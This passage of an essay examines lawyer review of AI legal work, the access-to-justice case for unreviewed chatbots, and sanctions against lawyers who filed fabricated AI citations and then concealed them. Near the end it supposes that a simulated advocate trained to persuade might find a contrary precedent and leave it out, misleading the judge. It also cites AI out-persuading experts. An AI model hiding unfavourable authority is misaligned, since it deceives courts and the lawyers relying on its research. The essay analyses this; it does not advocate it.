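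The catch rate can also fall while the reviewer works just as hard, because the remaining errors are harder to find. Suppose the 3% fault rate consists of 1% invented cases and 2% real cases that don't support the argument. The lawyer catches 99% of the invented cases, because she only has to look them up, but 60% of the others. The brief then has a 22% chance of containing a fault after review. If the tool stopped inventing cases, that chance would fall only to 21%, even though invented cases are the errors courts notice most easily. Charlotin's count could therefore fall a lot without much improvement in the briefs.

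Some errors would not appear in a count of citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. For example, a brief for the employee could hurt her case by volunteering that she had meant to resign, even if every citation in it were correct.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to supervise software used in government decisions. Green writes that the evidence suggests people cannot supervise the software as the policies expect, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He adds that the promise of supervision then makes a flawed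 system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts it without fixing it, and the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to supervise it.

Green wants an agency to justify using the software at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. He thinks the public should then be able to examine that justification. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the human reviewers.

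The AgentCourt statement is open to the same criticism. Chen and colleagues require qualified review before anyone applies the system's output, but they did not test whether lawyers could find the errors in a practised agent's argument. The agent had learned from debates scored mainly for persuasion, so errors in its arguments might be unusually hard to spot. A company that sold the system with the same statement could present it as safe because a lawyer would check it, then blame the lawyer when something went wrong.

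Defenders of review can argue that legal work differs from the decisions Green studied, and for citations and quotations this is a good argument. A lawyer can open a judgment and read it, whereas an official who sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend can't look up the right answer. Courts also punish lawyers who don't check, which gives them a stronger reason to pay attention than most supervisors of government software have. The argument is much weaker for a prediction about a settlement, because a lawyer who reads that the employee has a 75% chance of winning can compare that number only with her own judgment, which it may already have influenced.

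Imperfect review is better than none if people would use the tool anyway. Even a reviewer who catches half the faults reduces the chance of a faulty brief from 60% to 36% at the original error rate. But if a firm buys a bad tool only because it has been promised review, the reviewed briefs should be compared with the work the firm would have done without the tool, and they might be worse.

Law firms could fairly easily produce the evidence Green demands. A firm could plant a few known errors in AI drafts and measure how many its lawyers find, provided that it removes every planted error before filing. It could then replace the guessed 90% in the calculation with its own measured rate, and see which kinds of error its lawyers miss.

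### Whether review will stop being worth it

If models become more accurate than lawyers, a lawyer's changes might make the work worse. Research outside law already gives this objection some support. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

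A reviewer does harm by changing something that was right. If w is the share of correct items that she makes wrong, review improves accuracy only when

f × c > (1 − f) × w

If the tool gets 3% of items wrong and the reviewing lawyer catches 90% of those faults, she can spoil up to 2.8% of the correct items before she does more harm than good. If the fault rate falls to 0.1% and she catches half the faults, the limit is about one correct item in 2,000. A lawyer who opens the source will rarely replace a correct quotation with a wrong one, but she might easily spoil more than one in 2,000 judgments about which argument is strongest. The objection is therefore more serious for judgment than for checking against a source.

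Even harmless review can become too expensive. If the lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends ten minutes on each of the 30 citations, the check costs $1,500. At a 3% fault rate and a 90% catch rate, she finds an average of 0.81 faults per brief, at a cost of about $1,850 each. At a 0.1% fault rate, each fault she finds costs more than $55,000. Vaquill AI puts the median financial consequence at $3,000 among US lawyer cases that had one, so a firm concerned only with penalties would stop checking well before the fault rate fell to 0.1%. A client who could lose her case over a false citation might still want the firm to check.

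Software can reduce the lawyer's work by doing part of the checking. In one test in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that the researchers had put into excerpts from briefs, but it also raised many false alarms. If software reliably checked every citation and quotation against its source, the lawyer could spend her time judging whether the cases support the argument.

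The objection is weakest where the lawyer has information the model lacks. A more accurate model that never received the employee's evening email would still write that she did nothing to confirm her resignation. The lawyer corrects this error because she has the evidence and can talk to her client, and that benefit of review doesn't shrink as the model gets better at law. It would shrink if the model learned to request the email. The leading model in DLawBench omitted many questions of this kind, but newer models may omit fewer.

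### Catching errors and answering for them

Review gives a client two separate benefits. The lawyer may find mistakes, and she becomes responsible for those she doesn't find.

The first benefit depends on error rates. If models make fewer errors than lawyers when finding and quoting cases, the argument for having a lawyer repeat that work will disappear, just as accountants no longer redo a spreadsheet's addition by hand. Lawyers will still be useful for finding facts outside the file and working out what the client wants, at least until software does those things well too.

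Someone still has to take responsibility for an AI tool's errors, even as the tool becomes more accurate. A tool that is wrong in one brief out of 10,000 still harms that client, and she needs someone to correct the record and compensate her. Her own lawyer can do this even if he had no realistic chance of catching the error. But making him pay for it turns him into what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controls. It also gives the toolmaker little reason to fix the fault.

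A lawyer can take responsibility for work without reading every line of it. A doctor relies on a blood test without repeating the chemistry, because the laboratory has to meet standards and answers for its results. If a legal software company accepted similar liability for its citations, the employee's lawyer might reasonably check only a sample of them. She would still have to answer for the advice about the $15,000, because the company can guarantee that *Doe* exists and is described accurately in the brief, but it doesn't know whether her client can bear a year of litigation.

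## The objection from people without a lawyer

The employee who shouted "I resign" has a lawyer who can check a draft and call her about the $15,000, but many people have no lawyer. Suppose a tenant's heating fails in January, she withholds a month's rent, and her landlord sues to evict her. She can't afford a lawyer and the local legal aid office has no room for her case, but a chatbot can explain the court papers and help her answer them. Requiring a qualified lawyer to review its output before she relies on it would protect her from bad advice, but it would also leave her with no help, while her landlord would still have his lawyer.

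This objection requires only that a chatbot be better than whatever the tenant would do alone, even if it is worse than a lawyer. Tests that compare chatbots with lawyers therefore don't make the comparison that matters to her.

### How many people have no lawyer

The best-known figures on unmet legal need come from the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid organizations. Its *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. According to the *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary by the legal aid group PSLS, 74% of low-income households had at least one such problem in the previous year and 39% had five or more.

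The 92% includes problems for which nobody sought help, so it does not measure the share of problems that lawyers turned away. Among people who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Free legal help would therefore not reach everyone, although a person who would never call a lawyer might still type her problem into a chatbot.

The Legal Services Corporation's newest update, *LSC says $2 billion needed* (April 2026), repeats the 92% figure and adds that the organizations the corporation funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help. A single person qualifies with an income of up to $19,950, and a family of four with up to $41,250. Someone living alone on $25,000 earns too much to qualify but would struggle to pay a lawyer $300 an hour.

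### When unreviewed help is better than none

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 tenants face eviction and 300 of them can get a lawyer. With a lawyer, 60% keep their homes, compared with 30% of those who use an unreviewed chatbot and 20% of those who manage alone. If a rule takes the chatbot away from the other 700 tenants, 70 more of them lose their homes.

The rule could make up for this by stopping people from replacing a lawyer with a chatbot, as Graciela Dela Torre did. It saves more homes than it costs only if

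d(L − A) > u(A − N)

Here d is the number of tenants who would give up a lawyer for the chatbot, and u is the number who can't get a lawyer. L, A and N are the chances of keeping a home with a lawyer, with AI and with no help. In the example, the rule does more good than harm only if more than 233 of the 300 tenants would give up a lawyer for the chatbot.

The result changes if the chatbot is worse than no help. If tenants who used it kept their homes only 15% of the time, the rule would save 35 homes among the 700 tenants with no lawyer.

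Whether bad help is worse than none depends largely on whether the person is suing or being sued. A defendant who does nothing usually loses by default, so even a clumsy answer to the landlord's claim probably improves the tenant's position. An employee thinking of suing can do nothing and keep her filing fee, which is $405 in federal court. She may miss out on a good claim, but bad advice can leave her worse off than no advice. The objection is therefore stronger for the tenant than for the employee.

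Limited help may also achieve less than people hope. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy randomly offered full representation to some Massachusetts tenants facing eviction, and the others received limited help. About two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A companion experiment in another Massachusetts court found no clear difference. Both experiments compared a lawyer with limited human help, so they can't show whether limited help is better than nothing.

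### How many people use AI in court

Self-represented litigants are already using AI. Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of these litigants' filings, but that figure is misleading because the sample also includes lawyers' complaints.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, drew 200 federal civil complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 3.5% of those from 2024. The share tripled to 10.5% the next year and had reached 18% by early 2026. The public archive they used contains too few self-represented cases, so the true share may be higher.

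*The New Pro Se* examined only people without lawyers. It scored complaints on three features associated with AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some human writing has all three, so the study subtracted the share of complaints that scored as high before ChatGPT's release.

| Study | Complaints examined | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
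| Shah and Levy | Federal, with and without lawyers | 18.0% in early 2026 |
| *The New Pro Se* | Federal, self-represented, not on standard forms, in two broad categories | 13.9% above the level before ChatGPT |
| Stanford researchers | Santa Clara County, self-represented | 72% in 2026 |

The last figure comes from Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). The share was 19% in 2024, and about a third of complaints filed by lawyers in the county now show signs of AI too. State courts handle most evictions and debt cases, so this study is closer to the tenant's situation than the federal studies are, although a complaint is still filed by the person who sues.

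All these figures depend on error-prone detectors. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the main test of Pangram cited by Shah and Levy did not use legal text. It also warns that detectors tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers. The single flag among 800 older complaints answers the first point fairly well, but it answers the second less well because that sample probably contained few complaints by self-represented people writing in a second language.

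In a more worrying example from Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, since AI had almost certainly written those. This is sensible, but it may miss people who use AI carefully and rewrite the results.

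A detector also can't distinguish a person who used a chatbot only to fix her grammar from one who took legal advice from it and sued because it told her she would win.

### Whether the help improves results

Far more people now sue without a lawyer, but they don't seem to win more often. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year, or from about 11% to 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases. They then compared the outcomes of cases that ended within 180 days.

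| Outcome for self-represented cases | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

These results can support either side. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is "sort of unclear" whether people have gained greater access to justice in substance. But if twice as many people sue and the same share settle, twice as many get a settlement. The number rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those people might have received nothing without AI, but nobody knows how many, or whether their settlements were worth the trouble.

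In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, which AI provides, from effective access, which would mean obtaining a remedy. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that the study flagged for signs of AI and 53.6% of the rest. The win rates were 6.4% for flagged cases and 8.4% for the rest, but only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner, so the 6.4% represents three people. The study can't show what would have happened to the same people without AI.

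The new litigants don't appear to be mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Nearly all the growth Shah and Levy found was among plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Their data therefore provide little evidence about the tenant, who didn't choose to go to court.

More lawsuits also burden other people. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a filing, order or other event that may need attention from a judge or clerk. Cases were not yet taking longer, but a person with a good claim could eventually wait behind many weak ones.

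### Whether people discount the advice

Unreviewed advice would be safer if people were suspicious of it. In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Eike Schneiders, Tina Seabrooke and colleagues ran three experiments with 288 people who had no legal training. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, and about equally willing when they did.

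In the third experiment, participants could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But recognizing a chatbot's style doesn't reveal whether its advice is right.

Participants only said what they would do in imaginary situations, and someone about to lose her home might be more careful, but also more desperate. Still, the experiments suggest that a label saying "AI-generated" will not make people much more cautious, so a tool for people without lawyers has to be reasonably accurate to begin with.

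### Upsolve's free-speech argument

Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. The volunteers would help defendants decide how to answer the lawsuit and fill in a one-page form provided by the state courts. In 2022, Upsolve and a Bronx pastor who wanted to volunteer sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James. They argued that using the unauthorized practice laws against the program would violate their freedom of speech, because the volunteers would only talk to people.

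A federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the laws against the program while the case continued. He considered the laws a restriction on the content of speech, so they had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

In September 2025, the federal appeals court for New York overturned that order in *Upsolve v. James*. It agreed that the laws restricted the volunteers' speech but found them content-neutral, so the state had to meet an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back for the judge to apply it.

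Upsolve lost its protection, but it can still argue that banning free help with a one-page form restricts much more speech than is needed to protect debtors, many of whom would not answer at all without that help. The state can reply that bad advice harms debtors even when it is free.

A chatbot company would have a harder case than Upsolve, whose volunteers are people and would stick to one form and one kind of lawsuit. The company would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The company could also rely on its users' right to receive information. A program that only helps debtors fill in the state's form would have a better claim under *Upsolve* than one that advises on any legal problem.

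### Who reviews what

There are options besides a lawyer who checks everything and a chatbot that nobody checks. Several arrangements move the checking to a different person or stage.

| Arrangement | Who reviews what |
|---|---|
| Court chatbot limited to information | Court staff choose the source material and test the answers in advance |
| AI drafting at a legal aid office | A lawyer reviews every document before it goes out |
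| Licensed non-lawyers | The licensee checks and answers for the work, within set kinds of case |
| Regulatory sandbox | A state office assesses the service, then monitors its data and complaints |
| Promise not to prosecute | Nobody has to check an answer before the client uses it, unless the state makes this a condition |
| Garfield AI in England | The regulator assesses the firm, and its solicitors answer for the output |
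| AI checks on default judgments | Court reviewers check the papers of the person who sued |

A chatbot limited to legal information is the most cautious design, but even it is hard to build. NBC News reported in January 2026 that Alaska's courts had spent more than a year on a chatbot for probate, the handling of a dead person's property. An early version told people looking for legal help to try the alumni of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. A similar chatbot for housing, even one that made no mistakes, would still leave our tenant to work out how the rules apply to her broken heating.

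When a legal aid lawyer reviews letters drafted by AI, she remains responsible for them but spends less time on each one. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes a prototype for the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California, which can't answer an estimated 15,000 of the calls it receives each year. The program interviews a tenant with a disability and drafts a letter asking the landlord for an accommodation, such as permission to keep a service animal. A lawyer then reads the draft with a summary or transcript of the interview and must approve the letter before it goes out.

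The student designers estimated that the lawyer would need about 15 minutes to review each letter, instead of two or three hours to write it. In a 40-hour week, she could review 160 letters, compared with writing 16 at two and a half hours each. If those estimates are right, the objection is much weaker for standard letters, because requiring review would no longer mean that most people get nothing. But the students did not measure how many errors a lawyer would catch in 15 minutes, and she would easily miss a fact that the program never asked about.

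Licensed non-lawyers can also provide judgment at a lower price. Arizona licenses legal paraprofessionals to advise and represent clients in certain cases, including some housing and debt disputes. A US Justice Department program lets accredited non-lawyers represent immigrants through approved nonprofits. But that supply can shrink. Mobasher (2026) reports in *DOJ Has Approved Nearly Half as Many Applications for Legal Aid Program* that the program's approvals have fallen by about half this year.

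A regulatory sandbox lets a company offer a service that the usual rules would forbid, under supervision. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020, and it can admit software as well as people. The main advantage of a sandbox is that the regulator can compare complaints and results across many clients, which a lawyer reading one document can't do. But clients may never complain about bad advice if they don't realize it was bad.

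A state can also promise not to prosecute the makers of certain tools, perhaps on condition that they test the tools' answers and report mistakes. This is quick and cheap, and developers would know whether they risked prosecution. It would not protect them from a private lawsuit like Nippon Life's, and it would leave nobody accountable to the tenant for an error.

England has gone further by licensing a firm built around AI. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, which helps people and businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software drafts letters and court documents, but the client must approve each step and the system can't suggest case law. The firm's solicitors remain responsible, and co-founder Philip Young planned to check every document at first and only a sample later.

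Garfield AI is a good model of accountability because it is a regulated firm that clients can complain about. It is less convincing as an answer to unmet legal need, because its clients are people who are owed money, and some of the people they sue will have no lawyer.

Courts can use AI to help defendants without a lawyer, even if those defendants never appear or use a chatbot themselves. When a defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check the papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, major defects should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10%, inconsistencies meant that the debtor should have owed less. AI assistance reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their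 time by up to 34%, with the largest gains on requirements that involved searching through many documents.

### Whether the objection reaches simulated advocates

The objection is a good reason to allow tools built to advise people without lawyers, even if a lawyer doesn't read every answer. A useful tool would ask the tenant when the heating failed, what she told her landlord and what the court papers say. It would explain the landlord's side and tell her the deadline for filing her answer. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin to Help People Facing Court* (Ebron, 2026) announces a free app that offers litigation guidance to people without lawyers, but the announcement comes from the company that makes the app and includes no test results.

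The same reasoning does not make a simulated advocate a good adviser. The tenant's poverty does not make the advocate's speech for her a better guide to her chances, and anyone who can use a simulated advocate can probably ask a general-purpose chatbot to assess both sides instead.

Simulated advocates can help the tenant in one way, by letting her practice for next week's hearing, where she has to speak whatever her chances are. She asks one program to play the judge and another to play her landlord's lawyer, who argues that she never told the landlord about the heating. She realizes she needs proof, finds the text messages on her phone and prints them. After three attempts, she can explain in two minutes what happened.

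No lawyer reviews any of this, and requiring a review would be a mistake. The AgentCourt statement calls for review before any practical application, which could easily include a rehearsal for a real hearing. The tenant would lose useful practice and gain very little protection, because the real judge will hear her account and the landlord's lawyer will answer it. She should still check the law with the court's self-help center, because the program might not mention, for example, that in some states a tenant who withholds rent may have to pay the money into court.

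Outside the courtroom, the landlord's lawyer offers to drop the claim for rent if the tenant moves out within 30 days. She won nine of her ten rehearsals against the program's simulated lawyer, so she is inclined to refuse. She is now using the program to make a decision, but those wins are very weak evidence that she will keep her home. A legal aid lawyer who has only ten minutes for her that morning should spend them on the offer.

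## When an AI-written argument deceives a court

A tenant who rehearses without a lawyer's review can rely on the real hearing to correct her mistakes, because the landlord's lawyer will answer her and a judge will decide. But the hearing can correct them only if the people in the courtroom tell the judge the truth.

An argument misleads a court when it gives the judge a false belief about the law or the facts. This becomes deception when the person presenting the argument knows about the falsehood, or suspects it and avoids finding out. The program that wrote the argument has no duty to the court, so deception depends on what the person who filed it knew.

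### Arguments and false statements

An advocate may leave out the weaknesses of her case and argue for a reading of the law that she doubts. Under the official comment to the American rule on candour, published in Nebraska's version by the state's Judicial Branch, a lawyer need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law". Judges know this and discount her arguments, but they can't so easily discount her account of what a court held or what a witness said, because she presents it as something she has looked up.

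The brief for the employee who shouted "I resign" could contain both kinds of sentence:

| What the brief does | Whether the lawyer may do it |
|---|---|
| Argues that words shouted in a quarrel don't show a settled decision to resign | Yes, even if she expects to lose the point |
| States that the employee was still upset when she wrote the evening email | Yes, if there is evidence for it |
| States that the employee did nothing afterwards to confirm that she was leaving | No, if the lawyer has read the email |
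| Leaves the email out | Usually, unless the silence makes another statement misleading |
| Leaves out the state high court's 2019 decision on written confirmations | No, if she knows it is directly against her client and the employer's lawyer hasn't cited it |

### The duty of candour

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 sets out the duty of candour. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offer evidence that she knows is false. She must correct any material false statement she has made. If she later learns that material evidence she offered was false, she must take reasonable steps to correct it, which can include telling the court. The same rule requires her to disclose binding contrary authority, such as the 2019 decision.

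These duties last until the case and any appeal are over. Under the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, they can bind even a lawyer who has left the case, if she learns before it ends that her client defrauded the court while she was on the case. The duty to correct also overrides client confidentiality. If the employee's lawyer had filed the AI program's first draft and then found the evening email, she would have to tell the court that her client did confirm the resignation, even if that lost the case.

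The main limit of Rule 3.3 is the word "knowingly", which means actual knowledge, although a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances. A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it may not break Rule 3.3 at first, but she probably breaks other rules, such as Rule 11's requirement to make a reasonable inquiry. If she then discovers that the case is fake and stays silent, she also breaks her duty of candour under Rule 3.3.

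### From mistake to lie

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers defending the people who had filed ChatGPT's fake cases accidentally listed three of the same fakes in their own brief's table of authorities. They noticed and corrected the error themselves, and Judge Castel called it innocent.

Most of the cases that courts have punished began when someone failed to check the AI's work. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer with more than 40 years of experience according to Internet For Lawyers, took on the appeal of a man serving life for murdering the mother of his children. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected a "bulletproof summary". The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the resulting brief contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. Aarons called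 it an honest mistake. He may well have believed the summary, but he had not verified it. The risk was widely known by 2025, when he took the case, and one justice asked him whether he watched the news.

In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz researched a passenger's injury claim with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Schwartz had failed to find one himself, but assumed that ChatGPT must have found it somewhere. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the cases, they supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, partly because of "conscious avoidance". He also found that LoDuca had lied when he asked for more time because he was on vacation, since it was Schwartz who was away.

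Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, had never drafted the kind of motion his client needed, and he cited cases from ChatGPT without reading them, according to the Presiding Disciplinary Judge's *People v. Zachariah C. Crabill* (2023). Law360's *Colo. Atty Suspended For Using 'Sham' ChatGPT Case Law* (2023) reports that he discovered the problem with the cases before the hearing but did not tell the court. When the judge raised concerns, he blamed a legal intern. Six days later, he admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026).

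Other lawyers tried to make fabrications look like ordinary errors. The Fifth Circuit opinion mentioned earlier, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), lists 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements in one reply brief. One misstatement was that a court had reversed a penalty it had actually upheld. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked directly about AI, she said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges checked the free databases she named and found none of the quotations.

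The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerns Mike Sethi and William Rounds, two immigration lawyers in California who used law graduates without licences to write their briefs. No licensed lawyer read the cases cited. While preparing for the hearing, Rounds noticed that two of the cases did not exist. Sethi then filed a correction that called them typographical errors and replaced "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had different volume and page numbers and did not support the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The judges inferred that the two men had picked real cases with similar names to hide where the fake ones came from.

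In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family fight over an Oregon winery, three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. After the other side objected, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed new versions. Vaquill, which read the court's orders, reports that these deleted the fakes but kept the statements of law that the fakes had been cited to support. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that the judge called this an attempted cover-up. He also found that the client had probably used the AI herself, since nobody contradicted the evidence that she had. Brigandi has since told the court he never used AI, according to Vaquill.

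### How much honesty helped

In another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a law firm also filed two invented citations but promptly admitted it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that the firm's voluntary remedies satisfied the judge. Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025), which appears to cover the same dispute, reports that the lawyers gave up the related fees and promised to help educate the profession about AI.

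| Case | Response once the problem surfaced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* (2025) | Prompt admission and voluntary remedies | None |
| *Mata* (2023) | About ten weeks of evasion | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Crabill* (2023) | Silence, then blaming an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest conditional on probation |
| *Couvrette* (2025) | Deleted the fakes without explaining them | About $110,000 for two lawyers, and dismissal of the clients' claims |
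| *Fletcher* (2026) | Evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Lnu* (2026) | Claimed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| New Mexico appeal (2026) | Claimed an honest mistake, but the court found no remorse | $5,000, contempt and a disciplinary referral |

The table can't show how much of each penalty was for dishonesty, because the lawyers filed different numbers of fakes in different courts and most of the money in *Couvrette* was the other side's legal fees. The judges' explanations are better evidence. Elrod writes that the court would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit writes that its discipline, including the suspension, was severe because of the repeated failure of candour. Castel writes that if the lawyers had come clean soon after the airline's objection,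 "the record now would look quite different".

According to Vaquill, the judge in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, counted a lawyer's honesty in his favor but still fined him $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case.

Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a lawyer who discovers an AI error must immediately tell the court and the other side, describe the error and explain how it happened. Replacing a fake case with a real one is not enough, because it doesn't withdraw the lawyer's earlier claim that the fake case existed. The judges also hold that candour includes admitting uncertainty. Rounds could not have known that nobody had used AI, so his flat denial was false even if he wasn't yet sure that somebody had.

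A lawyer who finds an error before anyone else does may still be tempted to stay silent. Suppose that admitting it costs her C in wasted fees and embarrassment, and a failed cover-up costs K. If q is the chance that someone discovers the error, silence is cheaper when

q × K < C

If admitting an error costs a lawyer $1,000 and a failed cover-up costs $5,000, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the failed cover-up also brings a suspension, and the lost work raises the total to $50,000, the threshold falls to 2%. These costs are invented, but they show why a suspension is likely to deter silence more effectively than a modest fine, especially for errors that courts rarely catch.

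Clients have less control over the outcome. The family that Sethi and Rounds represented won their petition despite the fake citations. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* lost their claims without a ruling on the merits and had appealed by July 2026. The New Mexico defendant had a new lawyer, and the appeal was still pending in September.

### Fake witnesses and real emails

A judge can look up a doubtful citation, but doubtful evidence is harder to check because the only other source may be the person who offered it.

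In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer asked for judgment in their favor before trial and submitted videos of supposed witnesses. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the judge, Victoria Kolakowski, found the speakers monotone and robotic. The order, which EDRM quotes, mentions missing facial expressions and looping footage. One plaintiff told the court that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

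The metadata for one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running old software. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Kolakowski pointed out that Apple's AI features need a much newer phone, so they could not innocently explain the video's strange appearance. She dismissed the case permanently in September 2025, as Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* notes, and refused to reconsider in November.

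The videos did not fool this judge. They were poor fakes, and she was suspicious enough to ask questions. A better fake would show fewer of these signs, so we can't infer much from this case about how often courts would catch one.

Rule 3.3 binds lawyers, so it did not apply to these plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, but Kolakowski could still end their case. The rule would have stopped a lawyer from offering videos she knew were fake, but not a lawyer who believed the plaintiffs, unless she later learned the truth.

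The invented testimony in the New Mexico appeal was a false account of the evidence rather than false evidence. The error was clear from the trial transcript, but checking a transcript takes much longer than looking up a case name. Such errors are especially dangerous on appeal because the judges hear no witnesses and rely heavily on lawyers to point them to the right parts of the record.

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration, and Mediation* warns that judges and juries may dismiss genuine images and recordings as fabrications. The employee could claim that someone had faked her evening email, and her employer would then have to spend money proving it was real. Her lawyer could not make that claim if she had already admitted writing it.

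### What simulated advocates could add

The cases above mostly involve falsehoods that a careful reader could find in the brief. The Ninth Circuit considers inaccurate descriptions of real cases potentially more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. Elrod adds that the problem now often involves false quotations from real decisions. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the brief contains no citation to check.

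The duty to disclose contrary authority covers only authority the lawyer knows about. If the employee's lawyer did her own research, she would probably find the 2019 decision on written confirmations and have to disclose it. But if she asked a simulated advocate to research and write the employee's case, the program might find the decision and leave it out. She could then read every case in the draft, as the Ninth Circuit requires, and still not know the decision existed. The judge would be just as misled as if the lawyer had hidden the decision, even though she had not broken the duty to disclose it. She might, however, have failed in her duty of competence.

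Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer's experiment with Swiss rulings provides some evidence that models omit material when they are given a side to argue. AgentCourt's method could make this worse, because none of its scores directly penalizes leaving out a contrary case that the opponent also missed. Chen, Fan and colleagues did not test whether practice made their simulated lawyers less candid.

A second concern is that AI may be better than humans at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But unlike a judge, a person deciding whether to donate doesn't usually hear from a paid opponent or have to write a reasoned decision that a higher court can reverse.

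Tests with law-trained readers come closer to showing whether an AI-written argument can deceive a court, but they don't settle it. The experts who preferred SimCourt's lawyers to real ones judged how well the lawyers performed and did not have to decide who should win. The two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment often disagreed about which argument was better, so an argument that persuades one trained reader may not persuade another.

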